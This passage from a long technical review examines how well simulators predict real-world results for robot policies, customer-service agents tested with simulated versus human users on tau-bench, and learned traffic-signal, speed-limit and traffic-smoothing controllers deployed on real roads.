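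That is still a strong result, but the interval accounts only for chance in which eight policies were tested. It is also calculated as if they were a random sample of all policies, although they were the ones whose developers had released them. It leaves out the choice of scoring method, which matters more. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge instead of GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.944. With a plain success rate instead of the six-level scale, it was 0.901 under GPT-4o and 0.876 under Gemini, both below the interval. A correlation of 0.876 over eight policies has its own interval of 0.45 to 0.98.

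Jeon and colleagues had good reason to use the six-level scale instead of a plain success rate. In a generated video, an object may vanish just as the gripper closes on it, and a plain success rate would count this simulator error as a policy failure. Their scale gives three points when the video breaks down at that moment. Because the score reflects both the policy's actions and the simulator's errors, it can't be used to predict the real success rate. They also compared the scoring methods on the same eight policies, so only tests on new policies could show how well the best method works in general.

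With three policies, as in DREAM, the standard deviation in Fisher's formula is 1/√0, so the formula gives no interval. Even if simulated and real scores were unrelated, three policies would produce a correlation of 0.98 or more about 6 per cent of the time (assuming normally distributed scores), and the simulated and real rankings would match one time in six. Sato and colleagues found matching rankings on two tasks, which is better evidence than a match on one, but both tasks used the same three types of policy.

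The correlation also depends on how much the policies differ in ability. Suppose a simulator's scores equal the real ones plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation will be about 25 / √(25² + 5²) = 0.98 if the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, but only about 0.71 if they have a standard deviation of 5 points. Sato and colleagues trained one policy from scratch to widen the range of performance, and Wang and colleagues included policies whose training was unfinished. A wide range makes sense for testing whether the simulator measures ability at all. But a developer usually has to choose between two finished policies of similar quality, and a correlation measured over a wide range overstates how well the simulator can guide that choice.

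Jeon and colleagues' test of unusual settings has a different weakness, because it compares simulated results with the RoboArena ranking, which comes from ordinary rooms. They edited the opening images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine and an operating room, ran the policies there in simulation, and found a correlation of 0.970 with that ranking. The result shows that changing the background hardly altered the simulated order, but it is unknown whether the same order would hold for real arms in a mine.

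### When other researchers do the testing

Most of these figures come from the people who built the simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) instead compares three existing simulators, SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM. It covers five vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones. The researchers changed the tasks in four ways and calculated the Pearson correlation between simulated and real results for each.

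| What changed | SIMPLER | VLA-Arena | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, such as lighting or blur | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Layout of the objects | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Objects new to the policy | not tested | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

SIMPLER, which had agreed well with reality in its developers' own trials, came last. Li and colleagues had matched it to two robots, and the new study's real trials used a third, which may explain part of the drop. PolaRiS, a simulator that builds copies of real scenes from video, showed a similar drop. Kim and colleagues cite it as an example of strong correlation, but in SimFoundry's comparison its correlation was about 0.32 at most, more than 0.59 below SimFoundry's own. That comparison deserves some caution because it came from the developers of a rival. It also left out the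 extra training in the simulator that policies received in PolaRiS's own evaluation.

The correlations in the table are imprecise. With five policies, a correlation of 0.79 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.3 to 0.99, so these data can't establish that REALM is better than VLA-Arena. The real scores are also noisy, because each policy had only five real attempts per task under each kind of change. For some decisions, a low correlation does no harm. When the wording changed, SIMPLER's correlation was close to zero, but it still ranked the same policy first as the real trials did.

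The study also tested whether simulators can predict which kind of change hurts the policies most. On the real robot, new objects hurt performance most, followed by a new layout, new wording and a new appearance. REALM gave the same order. In VLA-Arena, a new layout hurt most by far and new objects much less, so a developer who relied on it would work on the wrong weakness. The researchers observe that the simulators that rank policies better also reproduce these weaknesses better. That is plausible, but three simulators are a small sample, just as three policies would be.

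Two further experiments suggest what affects how well simulated and real results agree. In the first, researchers replaced the banana in one REALM task with five other objects, such as a carrot and a hot dog. The success rates changed but the order of the policies did not, so a simulator may not need exactly the right objects to rank policies. In the second, they gave the policies a little extra training in REALM before testing them there. The average Pearson correlation rose from 0.785 to 0.878, and MMRV halved from 0.030 to 0.015. Without such training, a policy may fail in a simulator because the images are unfamiliar, even if it would work well on a real robot. Too much extra training made things worse, because the policies began to repeat fixed movements and the test no longer measured how well they would cope with something new.

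There is less evidence on whether simulators predict how real robots respond to specific changes. In simulated picking tests, Kim and colleagues found that the model π0.5 led its predecessor, π0, by 14 percentage points, but that the two scored within one point of each other when the instruction used wording common in their training data. Covering the camera on the arm's wrist cut π0.5's success rate to 2 per cent. These are useful hypotheses about real robots, but the 752 real episodes can't confirm them because they compare only overall success, not the effects of rewording an instruction or covering a camera.

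### Transfer and prediction

Robotics researchers also use "sim-to-real transfer" to mean how well a policy trained in a simulator performs on a real robot. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) names inaccurate simulation of the sensors and of the robot's movements as two obstacles to it. The two main remedies work in different ways and have different effects on how well simulator results predict real-world performance.

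System identification makes the simulator more like one particular robot. Li and colleagues took recordings of a real arm, sent the same commands to the simulated arm, and compared the two paths. They then adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping to minimise

(1/T) Σ ‖xᵢ − xᵢ′‖ + (1/T) Σ arcsin(‖Rᵢ − Rᵢ′‖ / 2√2),

where T is the number of time steps. The first term is the average distance between the real position of the gripper, xᵢ, and the simulated one, xᵢ′. In the second term, Rᵢ and Rᵢ′ are matrices that describe which way the gripper points, and the arcsine equals half the angle between the two directions. To reduce the visual difference, Li and colleagues also placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects.

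This kind of adjustment should help both transfer and prediction, because the same command then has nearly the same effect in simulation and in reality. It is also safer than the calibration Kadian and colleagues used. They chose the simulator settings that best reproduced their agents' real scores, and then reported how well the simulator reproduced those scores. Li and colleagues fitted the simulator to the arm's movements, so they could still use the policies' success rates as an independent test.

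The other remedy is domain randomization, described earlier, in which developers vary the simulator's physics between training episodes. They can also vary lighting and textures. *SIM2REALVIZ* (2021) describes this as treating reality as one more setting among many simulated ones. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit on a real two-armed robot. Policies that learned from 100 real demonstrations succeeded in 37 per cent of attempts in unfamiliar scenes. With the same number of demonstrations, the success rate was 48 per cent when lighting and textures were randomized, and 55 per cent with generated variations of whole scenes and objects. Each configuration had only 20 real trials, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

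A policy can transfer well to a real robot even when its simulated score is a poor forecast of its real performance. Suppose a specialist policy succeeds 95 per cent of the time when friction is close to 0.5 and 40 per cent of the time otherwise, while a generalist succeeds 85 per cent of the time at any friction. If a fifth of the simulated episodes have friction close to 0.5, the specialist scores 51 per cent in simulation and the generalist scores 85. On a real table with a friction of 0.5, the specialist is better by ten points. Training the generalist in varied conditions was sensible, but testing the two policies in those conditions ranks them incorrectly for this table.

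Kadian and colleagues' agents show the same split between training and testing. The simulator with full random movement error produced the best agent, but the one with no movement error predicted real performance best. Agents that used depth, measured or estimated, did better on the real robot after training with full movement error and no sliding (path efficiency of 0.74 and 0.66) than after training with sliding and no movement error (0.64 and 0.58). Agents that used only the colour camera did worse with the first kind of training (0.44 against 0.61). Because sliding and movement error changed together, it is unclear which made the difference.

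A simulation can also work well for testing policies but less well for generating training data. In DREAM, the simulated fruit task ranked the three policies correctly, with a correlation of 0.99. Sato and colleagues then used the same reconstruction to generate training data. One model, SmolVLA, succeeded in only one of 15 real trials (6.7 per cent) after training on 1,000 generated demonstrations, compared with four of 15 (26.7 per cent) after training on 100 demonstrations by a human operator. With so few trials, the difference is uncertain. A larger model, π0.5, did slightly better with the generated data, at 86.7 per cent against 80. Sato and colleagues attribute the lower value of each generated demonstration to unnecessary movements, such as frequent turns of the wrist. These movements make the training data worse but don't affect a test, because the policy being tested chooses its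 own movements.

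## Simulated users compared with human users

Researchers can also run paired trials of agents that talk to people, replacing the simulated customer with a human. Language models simulate survey respondents in social science and suppliers in Vending-Bench, but the most direct comparisons with people use tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark that Shunyu Yao and colleagues released in 2024.

### How tau-bench works

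Tau-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. In each task, a language model receives a written description of a customer and plays that customer in a text conversation. In one retail task, the customer wants to swap a desk lamp for the cheapest one, have the price difference refunded to a gift card, and know how much the refund will be. The agent being tested can't see this description. It has the company's rules and a set of tools for reading and changing records in a database. It must find out what the customer wants, check that the rules allow it, and make the change.

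When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. It also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed, such as the refund total. The agent scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

The customer's replies are part of the benchmark's transition rule, so a simulated customer who replies differently than a human would creates a transition gap.

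### Customers in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent, GPT-4o, on the retail tasks, at first changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. So two companies with equally good agents could report scores about nine points apart because they chose different simulated customers.

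The trial with people used 18 tasks chosen by difficulty. GPT-4o had attempted each task five times with another copy of GPT-4o as the customer, and the trial included three tasks at each possible success rate, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 20. People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each played the customer in four tasks.

With American participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2 per cent of conversations, compared with 50 per cent in simulation. The difference is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, where every simulated attempt had failed, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 per cent, it succeeded with people only 39 per cent of the time.

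The researchers summarised such errors with the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ w_b |sim_b − human_b|, summed over the difficulty levels b,

where sim_b and human_b are the success rates at that level and w_b is the level's share of the human conversations. For American participants, it was 15.1 percentage points. A level with a sixth of the conversations and rates of 60 and 39 per cent contributes 3.5 of them.

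Part of the error on the hardest tasks comes from the way Seshadri and colleagues selected them. A task with a 20 per cent success rate in simulation will fail five times in a row about one time in three, so some of the "0 per cent" tasks were probably not impossible even for simulated customers. This kind of chance does not explain the error on the moderate tasks well. The average simulated success rate across all retail tasks was about 68 per cent, so a task that scored 60 would, if anything, tend to score higher in further runs. But each level had only three tasks, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

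How closely the simulations matched reality also depended on who the participants were. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Participants | Agent's success (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
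| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two American groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Because race and dialect went together in the sample, the study can't show that dialect itself was the cause. The figures for older AAVE speakers are less certain, since they come from only 22 people. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

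Simulated customers were also misleading about why conversations failed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers, and decided who was responsible for each failure. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the simulated failures but only 24.5 per cent of the human ones. They blamed the customer alone for 40 per cent of the simulated failures and 62.2 per cent of the human ones. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on how the agent carries out requests and might neglect how it handles customers who misunderstand or leave things out.

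### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 tau-bench tasks with people as the customer and GPT-5.2 as the agent. They recruited 451 participants in the United States and had three different people attempt each task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

To measure how closely each model resembled the human customers, they devised the User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

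USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − ECE) + 100(1 − MAE)] / 6.

The four D terms cover behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives out information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each term is the average score of several measured habits. If a habit has the value M for the model and H for people, its score is 200 × min(M, H) / (M + H). For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages and people in 15.3 per cent, so the score for politeness is 200 × 15.3 / 64.3 = 47.6. Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29 per cent of people's, which gives a score of 6.7.

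ECE is the calibration error again, now as a fraction and with five levels of difficulty. After each conversation, people and the models answered the same survey about the agent. MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average difference between their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

When Zhou and colleagues compared groups of human participants with one another, the groups scored 92.7. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Models that were better at other tasks were not reliably better at playing customers.

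The index poorly predicts whether a simulated customer will give the right success rate, because only one of its six terms concerns success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error of all 31 models (0.081, the same as for human groups) but ranked 28th on the index. GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same index score, about 62, but calibration errors of 0.339 and 0.114.

### An easy mode

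The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers who volunteer information and stay cooperative when the agent makes mistakes. In one task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier typed only a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, and wasn't sure which order it was. That conversation took eight turns, compared with three when GPT-4o played the customer and explained itself in full sentences.

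The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't vary cooperation separately from other factors. A simulated customer may also follow the task description more accurately than a person. Success rates were lower with the four models trained to imitate users or people than with human users, which the researchers attributed to the models' difficulty in following the instructions. A simulated customer can therefore make a test harder without being more realistic.

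The study also compared tau-bench's automatic score with the participants' judgements. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those scored 1. The association between the two measures was weak (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1), and participants' ratings of efficiency and overall quality were almost the same whether a conversation had scored 0 or 1.

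The program may have been right in some of these cases, because a customer can't see the database and may be happy with a refund that breaks the company's rules. The program detects such mistakes but gives no credit for a conversation that the customer found helpful. Later audits also found errors in some of tau-bench's tasks and scoring. A high score predicts correct records better than it predicts satisfied customers, and a language model's ratings are not a reliable substitute for customers' own. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55 per cent of the rating scale.

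### Why the two studies differ

Both studies found simulated customers too polite, but their results on agents' success rates seem to conflict. Zhou and colleagues found that simulation clearly inflated success rates, while Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions and an average inflation of only about five points for American participants.

The choice of tasks probably explains some of this. Seshadri and colleagues used equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty level, whereas the full benchmark has more easy tasks. In their comparison across countries, tests with simulated customers consistently overestimated success on easy tasks, so a test with more easy tasks should overestimate success more.

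The population also matters. For speakers of Standard American English, the human and simulated averages were almost identical, at 50.6 and 50.0 per cent, so the average inflation came from the AAVE speakers. A difference in screening should have the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had played the role properly. Removing confused participants should raise the human success rate and reduce the apparent inflation. The studies also used different agents, and no one has tested both agents with the same people.

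Some of the conflict comes from using calibration error, which ignores the direction of each error, so random variation alone makes it greater than zero. Zhou and colleagues found an error of 9.6 points with GPT-4o as the customer, but also 8.1 points between groups of people. Seshadri and colleagues had no such baseline, so their 15.1 points can't all be attributed to the simulated customer.

### Whether the ranking of agents changes

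Neither study shows that simulated customers change the ranking of agents, because only one agent in each study was tested with human customers. Zhou and colleagues ran a second agent, Gemini-3.1-Pro, but only with simulated customers. The easy mode could change the ranking if it helps some agents more than others. For example, an agent that is bad at asking for missing details might gain the most from customers who volunteer everything.

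Evidence on ranking comes from other kinds of task. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, studied nine agents that helped people make things such as web apps and games. Six simulated users repeated 351 real sessions with these agents. A language model labelled each user reaction, and an agent's score rose when users accepted its work and fell when they corrected or rejected it. The researchers calculated the reference ranking in the same way from about 1,000 other real sessions per agent.

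Kendall's τ measures how well the rankings from simulated and real users agree. It is the number of pairs of agents in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine agents make 36 pairs. The best result, τ = 0.67, came from the simulated user developed for *SimulatorArena* (2025), a benchmark of maths tutoring and document writing. It put 30 pairs in the right order and six in the wrong order. A simulated user based on Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.44, with ten pairs wrong. Unrelated rankings of nine agents would reach 0.44 or higher about 6 per cent of the time. The same language model labelled the real and the simulated reactions, so its biases may have increased the agreement.

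*EIBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional support, reports Spearman correlations of 0.82 and 0.70 between human rankings of models and those from two simulated users. The two simulated users' rankings correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.93. Simulating the user with a second language model is therefore a weak check on a ranking, since both simulators may share the same biases. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranked several places lower with human judges than in either simulation.

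### Attempts to build more faithful users

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite but expressed uncertainty too often. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated customer a typical name and a city. Calibration improved by 7.9 points for India, barely changed for Nigeria and worsened by 8.6 points for Kenya. When they asked the simulated customer to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They took this as a sign that the results are sensitive to the prompt, but five runs per task are too few to tell. Even with the same prompt, a task the agent completes half the time would change level in three out of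 four repeats of the five runs.

A more elaborate method searches for instructions that make the simulated user hard to tell from a person. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that generates customer personalities. They kept the versions whose conversations best matched human ones, including those that Zhou and colleagues had collected. Human judges took the resulting simulated users for people 80.4 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as the standard simulated users. Agents trained with the new simulated users also did better with live users. As with robots, however, a simulator that is useful for training doesn't necessarily predict performance.

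Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) tested prediction directly in *CUEing User Simulators*, using 483 of the human tau-bench conversations. Their own method, CUE, learns from recorded conversations how users differ, then generates new users and turns them into written instructions. The table shows how many percentage points each method's success rate was from the human rate of 61 per cent.

| Model playing the customer | Standard prompt | Chopra and colleagues | CUE |
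|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 45 | 32 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 9 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 34 | 12 |

The personalities that Chopra and colleagues optimised to seem human made the predicted level worse with all three models. CUE clearly beat the standard prompt with only one of them. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, but they aren't especially favourable to that method either. Kantharuban and Mueller point out that they didn't test whether better agreement on success preserves the ranking of agents.

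Training on real customers' chats can make a simulator's individual conversations convincing. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, trained small models on about 88,000 technical-support chats. Human judges rated the best model's conversations almost as realistic as real ones. A classifier still distinguished them from real conversations with 97.7 per cent accuracy, perhaps because each conversation was plausible but the collection lacked the variety of real ones. The researchers didn't test whether the model gave support agents the right scores. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) offers more relevant evidence, finding that its trained simulators' ratings of assistants correlated better with real people's ratings than those of prompted models did.

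Seeming human may be the wrong target for simulated users. In *SimEval-IR*, Zerhoudi (2026) studied simulated users of search engines and found almost no correlation (0.09 over 48 cases) between how well they passed as human to a classifier and how well they ranked search systems. Ranking accuracy correlated more strongly (0.43 in magnitude) with how closely the simulated users matched real ones in how far down the results they clicked.

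Zhou, Hsu and colleagues introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent, and checked whether existing quality measures gave the faulty versions lower scores. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten, and three other sets of measures each detected five or six. All four missed the favouritism, although it changed the agents' ranks. Human raters who compared faulty and normal conversations picked out the faulty one 56 per cent of the time, little better than guessing.

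The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, though they had designed those measures with such failures in mind. They also found a similar problem in a simulated user they hadn't altered. It had asked two agents for a logo and a banner for a video channel. One delivered the image files, while the other supplied only text prompts for generating them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

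## Traffic and driving agents tested on real roads

Paired trials are rare on roads because researchers can't repeat a rush hour the way they can reset a robot arm and rerun a task. Developers usually test a policy by moving it from one simulator to another, or by installing it on a real road and comparing the traffic with that of a different period.

### How SUMO and CityFlow move vehicles

SUMO is a widely used open-source microsimulator, and CityFlow is a faster one that researchers built for training learned signal controllers. In both, the rule for following another car goes back to a model by Stefan Krauss, in which each driver goes as fast as possible without risking a collision if the car in front brakes. In Krauss's model, the highest safe speed is

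v_safe = v_l + (g − v_l τ) / (v̄/b + τ),

where v_l is the speed of the car in front, g the gap to it, τ the driver's reaction time, v̄ the average speed of the two cars and b their normal braking rate. Suppose both cars travel at 10 metres per second, 8 metres apart, with a reaction time of one second and braking of 4.5 metres per second squared. The safe speed is then 9.4 metres per second, so the driver behind slows a little. A car's next speed is the lowest of the safe speed, the speed limit and the speed it can reach by accelerating for one time step. SUMO usually subtracts a small random amount to imitate imperfect driving. Other rules decide when a car changes lanes or gives way.

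Simulation results depend heavily on the parameters. In the standard setting of Sim2Signal, the signal-control benchmark, cars accelerate at 2.6 metres per second squared and reach the speed limit about 5 seconds after setting off. In its snow setting, they accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared and need about 27 seconds, so far fewer cars get through a short green light.

The model's drivers are built to keep a safe distance, so it can't predict how often real drivers crash. Al Rafi and colleagues used near misses in SUMO as a substitute for crashes, counting moments when two vehicles were less than 1.5 seconds from colliding. CityFlow doesn't compute near misses or emissions. The benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues also has no pedestrians or lane closures.

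### A second simulator in place of the street

Al Rafi and colleagues trained controllers in CityFlow and tested them in SUMO, which stood in for the real world. They used ten road networks with one to sixteen signals, modelled on places in Tempe, Bullhead City, Cologne, Ingolstadt and Hangzhou. They created 33 versions of the four gaps and tried 18 methods of reducing the damage to two learned controllers: DQN, which estimates the future reward of each signal phase, and PressLight, which adds ideas from MaxPressure.

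Delayed light changes were the most harmful gap. In those tests, the controller chose a phase every 10 seconds, but the lights changed 20 to 60 seconds later, so two to six earlier choices were always waiting to take effect. Two methods removed most of the damage by predicting the traffic when the new phase would begin. Another method, which trained the controller with the delay but let it choose according to the current queues, helped much less, so training with the delay was evidently not enough without predicting the traffic after it.

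The severity of a gap didn't predict how much of the loss a method could recover. Restrictions on the order of signal phases were among the least harmful gaps, and methods for handling them also worked reliably. Failed detectors caused the smallest typical loss of any sensor fault, but with the DQN controller even the best method tended to increase that loss. Only one method helped when the real objective differed from the training reward. It kept the original policy among its candidates, so it could never do worse than no correction.

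Congestion also affected the size of the losses. The largest were in Bullhead City, on two of the more congested networks, and the smallest were at a lightly used junction in Ingolstadt, where the best methods brought no improvement. One would expect this, because a junction with spare capacity soon clears the cars held up by a bad decision, while at a full junction those cars add to a growing queue.

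The order of severity partly depends on how large Al Rafi and colleagues made each gap. They based the lower rates of detector failure on field data, including a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which a quarter sent no data. Delay might have ranked lower if the benchmark had used delays of 5 seconds instead of 20 to 60. The recovery figures are also somewhat inflated, because they come from the five best evaluations of each policy and a single random seed.

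A more basic limit follows from the definition of the sim-to-real gap. For the same policy π in simulators A and B,

sim_A(π) − sim_B(π) = G_A(π) − G_B(π),

where G is each simulator's own gap from reality. Any error that the two simulators share cancels out. CityFlow and SUMO used the same road layouts, traffic demand and signal settings here, along with similar rules for following other cars. If the demand figures were wrong, or if real drivers changed their routes in response to a new controller, both simulators could be wrong by the same amount and the test would show no gap.

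Simulator tests are still useful for finding causes, because researchers can change one thing at a time, whereas many things change at once on a real street. Simulation can also rule out fragile policies. A controller that fails in SUMO when a fifth of its detectors stop working isn't ready for a city where that many are broken. But success in SUMO doesn't show how many seconds drivers would save on a real street.

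The calibration results show that controllers can rank differently even in two similar simulators. Before adding any gap, Al Rafi and colleagues adjusted the vehicles so that a policy's average travel time in SUMO was within about 19 seconds of its time in CityFlow. That error is small compared with the losses of hundreds or thousands of seconds that some gaps caused, but large compared with the differences between good controllers. DQN and PressLight ranked in the same order in both simulators on only six of the ten networks. On the sixteen-signal Hangzhou network, PressLight was 5.9 seconds faster than DQN in CityFlow but 8.0 seconds slower in SUMO. The researchers chose versions of the controllers for their similar times in the two simulators, so these figures may not reflect either controller's best performance.

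### Learned signals at 22 junctions

Field tests of learned signal controllers are scarce. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a three-month trial at 22 junctions in two cities in *FuzzyLight*. They believe it was the first of its kind, although another team has deployed a learned controller in the Xishan district of Wuxi, China. The *FuzzyLight* system learns only part of the task. Cameras and radar count the waiting vehicles, and a fixed rule gives green to the phase with the most. A neural network then sets how long the green lasts, within set limits.

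The baseline was a month of traffic under signal timings set by experts. The table shows the percentage changes that Li and colleagues report.

| Measure | Peak | Daytime | Off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles served, City 1 | +36 | +22 | +3 |
| Vehicles served, City 2 | +24 | +37 | +5 |
| Stops, City 1 | −46 | −11 | −48 |
| Stops, City 2 | −38 | −4 | −50 |

The 48 per cent gain in efficiency reported in the abstract matches the fall in stops in City 1 at off-peak times. Stops there also fell sharply at peak hours, but they barely changed in City 2 during the day.

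The controller alone can't easily explain the increases in vehicles served. A junction can't serve more vehicles than arrive, apart from those already queuing. The daytime period lasted six hours, so a 37 per cent increase amounts to more than two hours of the earlier traffic, far more than any queue could hold. More vehicles must have arrived, perhaps because of the season or because drivers switched from other roads. The increase is a real benefit only if drivers came because the signals had improved, rather than because demand rose for other reasons. Data from similar junctions that kept their old timings over the same months would help to separate these explanations.

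The trial also can't confirm the simulated results, because the simulations covered other cities (Jinan, Hangzhou and New York) and measured average travel time instead of stops. In one simulated Jinan scenario, average travel time was 428 seconds with fixed timings and 254 with FuzzyLight. Advanced-MP, a rule that involves no learning, also achieved 254. In the street trial, the city authorities allowed Li and colleagues to compare FuzzyLight only with the existing timings. The street results therefore support the claim that a responsive controller can beat those timings, but they don't show that learning improves on a good rule.

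Sensor noise could change which controller is best. In the same simulated scenario, the learned controller Advanced-CoLight was 19 seconds faster than MaxPressure with clean data and 67 seconds slower once Li and colleagues added noise. FuzzyLight's travel time rose by only 10 seconds, to 264, but it had an advantage in that test because it includes a step designed to remove this kind of noise. Forecasting the ranking on a real street would require knowing what errors that street's detectors make.

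### Learned speed limits on Interstate 24

A longer-running deployment controls electronic speed limit signs on Interstate 24, a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on eight simulated signs along seven miles of road, then used it for 67 real signs along 17 miles in both directions. Since 8 March 2024, the policy has set each sign's limit between 30 and 70 miles per hour every 30 seconds, to slow drivers gradually before they reach a queue.

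Before the launch, Zhang and colleagues published a forecast from simulation that traffic would move better under the policy than under the rule-based algorithm then in use on the road, with less variation in speed. Their field report measures how often the policy's choice reached the sign without the safety rules correcting it. It doesn't compare travel times or crashes before and after the launch, so it doesn't test the forecast.

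Over about seven weeks and 8.9 million decisions, that share was 81.3 per cent westbound and 87.3 per cent eastbound. The often-quoted 98 per cent covers the whole day and leaves out ten signs with lower legal maximums, where the safety rules constantly had to reduce the policy's choice of 70. For the remaining signs, the share was 93.1 per cent in the westbound morning peak and 86.6 per cent in the eastbound afternoon peak, when the choice of limit matters most. Even these figures omit some restrictions, because one safety rule removes forbidden choices before the policy picks a limit, and Zhang and colleagues count the result as the policy's own decision.

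Zhang and colleagues also compared the policy's observations in the simulator with those on the road using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the points of one sample must move to turn it into the other. Observations from ten real days differed from one another, but they differed more from the simulated ones. They call the policy robust because the safety rules still seldom intervened. This is evidence that the policy produced acceptable speed limits in unfamiliar traffic, but not that those limits prevented crashes or shortened journeys.

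Zhang and colleagues describe SPECIALIST, an older system that came closer to an answer, though it used traffic theory instead of learning. The algorithm reduced travel times in simulation before engineers installed it on 14 kilometres of the Dutch A12 motorway, where it cleared the moving jam in nearly 80 per cent of the cases in which it switched on. This result supports the mechanism behind the simulated forecast but doesn't test the predicted saving in travel time.

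### One hundred cars in the morning rush

An experiment on the same motorway tested cars that smooth traffic. In dense traffic, one driver brakes, the next brakes slightly harder, and this grows into a stop-and-go wave that travels backwards along the road. A car that leaves a larger gap can absorb part of the wave, which saves fuel for both that car and those behind it.

In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) estimated the savings in simulation. They replayed the recorded speed of a real car on Interstate 24 at the head of a line of 200 simulated vehicles, eight of which used a learned controller. They did this with six recordings and compared the results with a line of only simulated human drivers.

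With lane changes allowed, average miles per gallon rose by 6.1 to 15.4 per cent. The largest gain means 13.3 per cent less fuel per mile, not the saving of over 15 per cent that Lichtlé and colleagues describe. In the test with that gain, 5 per cent fewer vehicles also got through.

The forecast gains depended on whether the simulation allowed lane changes. Without lane changes, they ranged from 4.3 to 20.0 per cent. Allowing lane changes cut the gain on one recording from 17.1 to 8.4 per cent and raised it on two others. Lichtlé and colleagues also set the simulated human drivers so that waves would grow at speeds below 18 metres per second (about 40 miles per hour), which made savings easier to achieve. Real drivers do amplify waves, but the possible saving depends on how strongly they do so.

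The road test took place in November 2022. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how more than 150 hired drivers took turns driving 100 cars on set routes during the morning rush. A central program used live traffic data to suggest speeds, and a controller in each car combined the suggestion with information from the car's own sensors. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned controllers in the fleet. On a four-mile stretch, 276 roadside cameras tracked every vehicle, including those outside the experiment.

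The simulated gains are an imperfect forecast of this test's results. Lichtlé and colleagues presented them at a conference in September 2023, ten months after the test. Their controller also sets a car's acceleration directly, while 97 of the 100 test cars were Nissans that the test system could control only by changing the cruise-control settings. Even a precise measurement of the fuel saved would therefore have been for a somewhat different system from the simulated one.

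Lee and colleagues describe individual traffic waves but don't report an overall fuel saving. On 16 November, for example, two cars with active controllers weakened a wave. It grew again as four test cars with inactive controllers drove through it, then shrank when it met several cars with active controllers. The same morning, a patch of high fuel use coincided with a group of cars whose controllers were inactive. Lee and colleagues conclude only that the cars may have helped.

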